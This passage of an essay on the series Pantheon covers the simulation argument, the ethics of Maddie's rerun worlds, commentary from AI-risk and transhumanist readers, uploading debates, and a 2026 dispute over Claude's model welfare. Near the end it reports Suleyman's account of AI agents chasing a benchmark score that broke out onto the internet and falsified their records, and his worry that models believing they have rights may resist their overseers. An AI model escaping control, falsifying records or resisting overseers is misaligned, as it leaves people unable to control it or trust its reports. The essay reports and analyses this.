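The best-known argument about such worlds is by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), he assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious, and argues that at least one of three statements must be true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can simulate their ancestors in detail.
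2. Almost none of the civilisations that could run many such simulations choose to.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument is a matter of counting. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that survive long enough to run simulations and also choose to, and let *N* be the average number of complete histories that each of these runs. If every history contains about as many people, then:

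**share of people who are simulated = *f* × *N* ÷ (*f* × *N* + 1)**

Suppose that only one civilisation in a million survives, that only one in a thousand of the survivors is interested in simulating histories, and that each interested one runs a billion of them. Then *f* × *N* is 1, and half of all people are simulated. If each runs a trillion instead, the share rises to 99.9%. *Pantheon* presumably has one original history. If it were rerun in full two billion times, someone with no clue which world they were in should put their chance of living in the original at about one in two billion.

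Maddie's computer, which is powered by a star, could easily handle numbers of this size. Bostrom estimated that simulating all the thinking humans have ever done would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² every second. Even on the higher estimate, that planet-sized computer could simulate a billion human histories in about 17 minutes.

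Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly equally among the three statements. The series assumes the third, since its civilisation survives and one member, Maddie, runs billions of simulations. It also gives a reason to doubt the second, which requires nearly everyone with enough computing power to refrain from running them. Maddie runs hers because she misses her family, and with a star to power them she needs neither a government's approval nor a research programme. If the biological theorists of consciousness are right, though, nobody in her worlds feels anything, and neither the counting argument nor the moral problem arises.

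### The people inside

If the people in Maddie's worlds are conscious, she is responsible for a great deal of suffering. In every rerun that follows the story closely, Chanda is awake while the laser burns away his brain, Prasad's children die in a fire, and Safe Surf kills Dave and many strangers. Laurie, who asked not to be restored, comes back each time. The series doesn't reveal how many of the worlds reach these events. If a billion did, with eight billion people in each, then eight billion billion people would have lived through the crisis without agreeing to it.

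Maddie could reply that these people would not otherwise exist, and that most of them probably find their lives worth living. Parents also create people without asking them. Bostrom makes a similar point when he considers whether ethics might stop advanced civilisations from running simulations. He is not sure that creating a human race is wrong, since people generally think it is good that humanity exists. Maddie could add that she can't edit out the pain, because a Caspian with an easier life would be somebody else. She can also give the dead a happy life afterwards, as she does for Dave.

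This is a serious defence, but the comparison with parents fails in an important respect, because parents cannot abolish disease or murder, whereas Maddie controls the world in which these things happen. She could stop the fire in Prasad's house but lets it burn because she wants the history to come out right. That explains her choice but doesn't justify it to Prasad's children, who gain nothing from Caspian's return. The series also shows her giving the happy afterlife only to her own circle. Even if she gave it to everyone, Bradley and Saad's objection would still apply, because a later benefit doesn't undo an earlier harm.

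Maddie might have been able to simulate her worlds with less suffering. Bostrom discusses simulations in which only a few people are conscious and the rest behave as if they were. He also mentions, as a far-fetched possibility, that simulators might skip painful experiences and leave false memories of them. If either method would work, most of the suffering in Maddie's worlds is unnecessary. But perhaps only a conscious mind can behave like a person for a whole lifetime, much as Logorhythms could not get good work out of David without running nearly all of his mind.

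The decision to start over raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Maddie and Caspian can accept the pain for themselves, but the bullied fourteen-year-old who wakes up that morning will not remember accepting it, and nobody consults the other people in her world.

### Whether she gets Caspian back

The Caspian whom Maddie first lost died of the damage Safe Surf had done to his code. MIST had found only one way to repair him without sacrificing his identity, but it needed code from an uploaded Dave, and both parents opposed it. The Caspian Maddie gets back comes from a rerun. Unlike an upload, which copies a particular brain, a rerun produces a new person and puts him through the same events. On Parfit's view, a perfect match might be enough for survival. But then an equally well-matched Caspian from any other world would have just as good a claim, and Maddie takes only one.

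Earlier in the series, Logorhythms tried to recover the dead Holstrom by repeating his life. It gave his clone, Caspian, a similar childhood, with a violent father, a mother with a broken arm and a girlfriend modelled on the one Holstrom had lost. Caspian turned out so different that he died to stop Holstrom. Maddie's method is far more exact, since a simulation can reproduce details that actors and a script cannot. Still, she is doing to Caspian what the company did to him, although the series presents the company's attempt as a crime and hers as a love story.

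The question of identity is simpler for the audience. If the episodes show the rerun, the man who comes out of the simulation is the Caspian they have watched all along, and he remembers his life because he lived it there. But Maddie has to wonder whether he is her Caspian, because she lost hers more than 100,000 years earlier.

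## How people who discuss uploading and AI have read the series

### A warning about take-off

*AMC's animated series "Pantheon" is relevant to our interests* (Ben Smith, 2022) recommended the series to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often debate the risks of advanced AI. It appeared on 10 October 2022, three days before the season one finale. Smith read the series as the story of a fast take-off, a jump from human-level to far greater machine ability within months or less, too quick for institutions to respond. Forum readers usually worry about take-off in AI, but Smith thought the dangers in the series were remarkably similar. He found many of the plot devices unrealistic, but was convinced by the way technology and geopolitics interact and by how a few events at the right moment decide the course of everything that follows.

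Smith did not list those events, but the episodes just before his post contain obvious candidates. Chanda sends the blueprints for UIs abroad because he wants more UIs and hopes to guide them. Soon six governments are using UIs against each other. The governments hide the integrity flaw, presumably because a UI who knew that the work was killing it might stop. Their UIs refuse to believe David's warning, and by then no government can safely give up its UIs unless the others do too.

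In the finale, Caspian wants to dismantle the whole programme. Pope tells him that people will exploit UIs whatever he does, so he should pick one he trusts, cure it and let it rule the rest. Some people who fear AI argue similarly that a careful group should build the most powerful system before a careless one does. Season two casts doubt on this idea. Pope turns out to have his own candidate, Holstrom, and deletes the cured David. Joey refuses the job, and Caspian rejects Yair after seeing his memories. Caspian finally volunteers himself because he can find nobody else.

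"Arms race" describes this better than "take-off" does, because what grows in season one is the number of UIs and of states that own them. In the usual AI take-off scenario, a system improves itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. A UI is a human mind running fast, and the integrity flaw damages it when it runs faster. A commenter in The Motte's *Friday Fun Thread for February 28, 2025* admired the series for making UIs powerful but still subject to hard limits such as computing bandwidth. The blogger joshnroy also took the series as a warning about superintelligence and its alignment, meaning whether its aims match ours, but noted that this superintelligence is human.

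Geoffrey Miller, who has studied cognitive biases on and off for thirty years, objected in the comments under Smith's post, apparently without having seen the series. He was tired of AI fiction that relies on an evil corporation, plucky young friends fighting for humanity, and speeches about human emotion. He blamed lazy screenwriters for misleading the public about the risks and wanted people in AI safety to write an explicit critique. Smith agreed and was already working on the biases that might mislead people about AI, but he thought the series' evil corporation became a bit more nuanced in later episodes.

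Season two weakens that reply. Its villain, Holstrom, is a stock figure, a billionaire who contaminates vaccines to start a pandemic. Much of the worry about AI concerns well-meaning developers whose systems turn out to pursue goals they didn't intend, but a viewer could easily conclude from Holstrom that the danger comes from wicked people and that a good person in charge would remove it. Safe Surf is closer to the worry about AI, since the government only wanted to restore the internet.

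### Fans and critics

LaForge (2023) was a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. In *Film Review*, a post to the Extropy mailing list, an old forum for transhumanists, he called season one one of the best transhumanist stories he had ever watched. He found its near future "incredibly realistic" and thought that the viewer's empathy for the characters, uploaded or not, drove the whole story. Unlike Smith, who saw the series as a tool for alerting the public to a danger, LaForge saw a family drama about greed, loss and what it means to be human. He wrote nothing about take-off or arms races.

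The series reached a much larger audience when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed it on X in August 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Altman shares first glimpse of GPT-5 via Pantheon screenshot*, someone asked him whether the then unreleased GPT-5 would recommend it too, and he replied "turns out yes" with a screenshot. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman just teased GPT-5 with one question* (2025) dates the reply to 3 August and gives the prompt as "What is the most thought-provoking show about AI?" GPT-5's answer described *Pantheon* as "cerebral, emotional, and philosophically intense" and cited its perfect critics' score on Rotten Tomatoes.

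A model that repeats good reviews adds nothing to them, and neither report quotes a reason from Altman. The incident is therefore better evidence of the series' popularity than of its influence on OpenAI. It also shows how readily people treat a story about uploads as one about AI. Digital Watch even described the series as exploring general AI.

Andrew Edwards, a novelist, took Altman's approval of the series as a bad sign in The Blaze's *Sam Altman loves this TV show*. He accused the series of "all but advocating" a slow move to a society of implants and altered human nature. He wrote that its world has no nature and no reachable God, and that after all the corporate evil, the series assures viewers that everything will be fine. He also thought the first episode, with some reviews and summaries, was enough to get the gist. Much of the evidence against his reading comes after that episode,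 including the laser burning through Chanda's brain and Laurie's request to stay dead. But the ending gives his charge some support. Maddie resists uploading for decades, then gives in and gets her family back, and nobody who keeps a body receives anything comparable.

Emily Herring drew nearly the opposite conclusion in The New World's *What happens when tech outpaces ethics?* She praised the series for avoiding "facile technophobia" and for not presenting any position as obviously correct. She reads it as showing technology moving too fast for ethics to keep up. Companies enslave UIs before anyone has settled what a UI is, and later the UIs have to slow their speech so that the remaining, increasingly isolated humans can follow it.

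Herring's own doubt about uploading comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued in the 1940s that consciousness is inseparable from how the body moves and perceives. If he is right, an upload's experience would be completely unlike the original's. Herring credits the series with taking this seriously, since some of its UIs cannot function without projecting an image of the body they used to have.

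Silverstein told Freethink that he is a "techno-realist" rather than an optimist or a pessimist about technology, and that his expectations depend mostly on human nature. His writers called the tone of the series "Rainbow Mirror", in contrast to the gloom of *Black Mirror*. He wanted to explore living alongside UIs, and thought the plot in which AI becomes self-aware and wipes people out was worn out. Safe Surf still becomes self-aware and starts killing people, although it can be talked into leaving. Silverstein agrees with Herring about the speed of change. He would presumably answer a critic like Edwards by saying that technology comes from people, who can therefore take responsibility for it.

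The characters disagree about much the same thing as the critics. As PopMatters notes, Laurie tells the world "We are you", while Chanda calls UIs "our kind" and no longer thinks of them as human. Herring's reading fits most of the series, where people lose a great deal by uploading, and Edwards's fits the last episode, where Maddie can undo most of the losses.

### What people cite when they debate uploading

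*Pantheon* has little influence on technical discussion. One of the fullest public debates about a plan to upload humans is *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue between the researcher known as davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and their host, jacobjacob. Davidad had presented a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Its attraction was safety, since people could upload AI alignment researchers and run them faster instead of slowing AI down.

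Much of the dialogue is about cost. To make fine structures visible, technicians would expand the tissue elevenfold in each direction, so a brain and spinal cord of 1,400 cubic centimetres would fill about 1.9 cubic metres. A light-sheet microscope images around 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. Finishing within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scanning with X-rays from particle accelerators might cost $3 billion, but X-rays can distinguish very few of the proteins in a neuron's membrane. Davidad was about 70% confident that those proteins would be an obstacle, because they determine how a neuron responds to its inputs.

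The comments under the dialogue raise a more basic problem. Davidad expected that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter replied that such an upload would be little more useful than GPT-4. Davidad also did not think that solving the memory problem would save the world, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing uploading. Another commenter, jbash, doubted that anyone but fanatics would volunteer for a destructive scan. Someone replied that they would probably volunteer if they were dying of cancer.

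That is almost exactly David Kim's decision, yet nobody in the dialogue or its comments mentions *Pantheon*. One reason may be that AMC had withdrawn season one that January and Netflix had not yet picked it up. But jbash did refer to another work of fiction, warning against bringing "MMAcevedo scenarios" closer, and did not explain the phrase.

The phrase comes from "Lena", a 2021 short story by qntm written as an encyclopedia article. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) summarises it as the history of the first brain scan, MMAcevedo, which becomes popular in 2031 and which people overuse until it is obsolete. The scan works in warehouses and drives vehicles. In a Hacker News discussion, *Lena by qntm (2021)*, the commenter TophWells argued that the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights, in which bland jargon about a worker staying "relatively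 docile" hides torture. TophWells also pointed out that the technology makes little sense, because its users have to win the scan's cooperation again at every start when they could do it once and save the result.

"Lena" is therefore no better than *Pantheon* as a guide to engineering, but it is more practical as shorthand. It takes minutes to read, whereas the series lasts about eleven hours, and it gives people a name for what they fear. It is also bleaker. Chanda escapes his loop after an episode or two and takes revenge, while MMAcevedo has no way out and, unlike David Kim in the series, no daughter looking for him. On LessWrong's topic page for whole brain emulation, a repost of "Lena" is among the fifteen posts shown first, and *Pantheon* is not.

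Some people oppose emulation research altogether, and *Pantheon* plays no part in their case either. They do not object to uploads as such, and many of them think a human upload might be safer than an AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody will reach a whole emulation without first making partial ones, or at least the tools for them.
2. A partial emulation that captured, say, how neurons learn would already be powerful.
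3. AI companies would take it and use it to make their systems more capable.
4. Those systems would arrive before any human upload could help to control them.

On this view, the research does harm until it completely succeeds, and it will probably stall before then. Such a long project would be hard to keep secret. Leaving out the learning rules would make the work safer, but the resulting mind would be accurate for about a minute. Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make the result more capable but no more human, which would remove the reason for trusting it. The second step is the weakest, because AI has so far taken few ideas from detailed study of the brain. The reply is that neuroscience has not yet advanced enough to offer many.

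Logorhythms is the kind of company these critics fear, because it runs the useful parts of David before it runs all of him. But the partial version never works properly in the series, so anyone who took that as a forecast would worry too little about partial emulations.

### From uploads to present AI systems

Mercator saw a likeness between the scan in "Lena" and a language model, because people treat both as tools. The likeness is much weaker for consciousness. The living David was conscious, and if emulation preserves whatever made him so, his upload is conscious too. When the upload says that he misses Maddie, his words are as good evidence of his feelings as they were when he had a body. A language model isn't a copy of a conscious person. Developers train it on text in which people describe their feelings, so it could produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Coming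 to believe that David is a person therefore gives a viewer no reason to believe that a chatbot is one.

A dispute in 2026 was about what to do without that evidence. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, does not claim that Claude can suffer. In an earlier announcement, it described itself as "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models and favoured precautions that are easy to take, such as letting a model leave a distressing conversation (ETCentric, *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being*). *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values in training, takes the same position and calls the question "live enough to warrant caution".

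Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, attacked this approach in September in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman 2026), making three arguments about consciousness and one about control. First, he argues that Anthropic's evidence is circular, because the company trains Claude on a text that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty are a product of that training. Second, he argues that Anthropic teaches Claude human traits and then finds it humanlike. Third, he argues that consciousness probably depends on living tissue and on an organism's drive to keep itself alive and stable, which language models lack.

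The first two arguments do not apply to David, because he loved his family long before Logorhythms had any code to train. They are strong against Claude, but a company that trained its model to deny having feelings would also learn nothing from the denials. The third argument implies that David, like Claude, is not conscious. Suleyman admits that the science of consciousness is unsettled, so his statement that "AIs are not conscious" is stronger than his evidence. He is right, however, that one answer to an open question can be more likely than the other.

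Suleyman argues that a model which believes it has rights may resist the people in charge of it. He describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise a benchmark score, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke out onto the internet and falsified their records. He asks readers to imagine the same agents convinced that they were unjustly imprisoned. The incident shows that control is already difficult, but it is weaker evidence that concern for AI welfare would make control harder, because by his own account the agents were pursuing a score, not freedom.

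TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reported that he also criticised Anthropic's protections for its models in a podcast interview. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* added that he objects to what Anthropic teaches Claude, and that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures. Protecting a model is partly separable from teaching it about its welfare, since a company could let a model leave a distressing conversation without training it to think it has rights.

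Chanda's story fits both sides of the dispute. He becomes dangerous once he understands what Alliance has done to him, which is what Suleyman fears. But Alliance had kept him docile by making sure he did not know, which was part of the wrong it did him. Training a model not to think of itself as having interests does not harm it if it has none, but if it does have them, its developer would be doing something uncomfortably close to what Alliance did.
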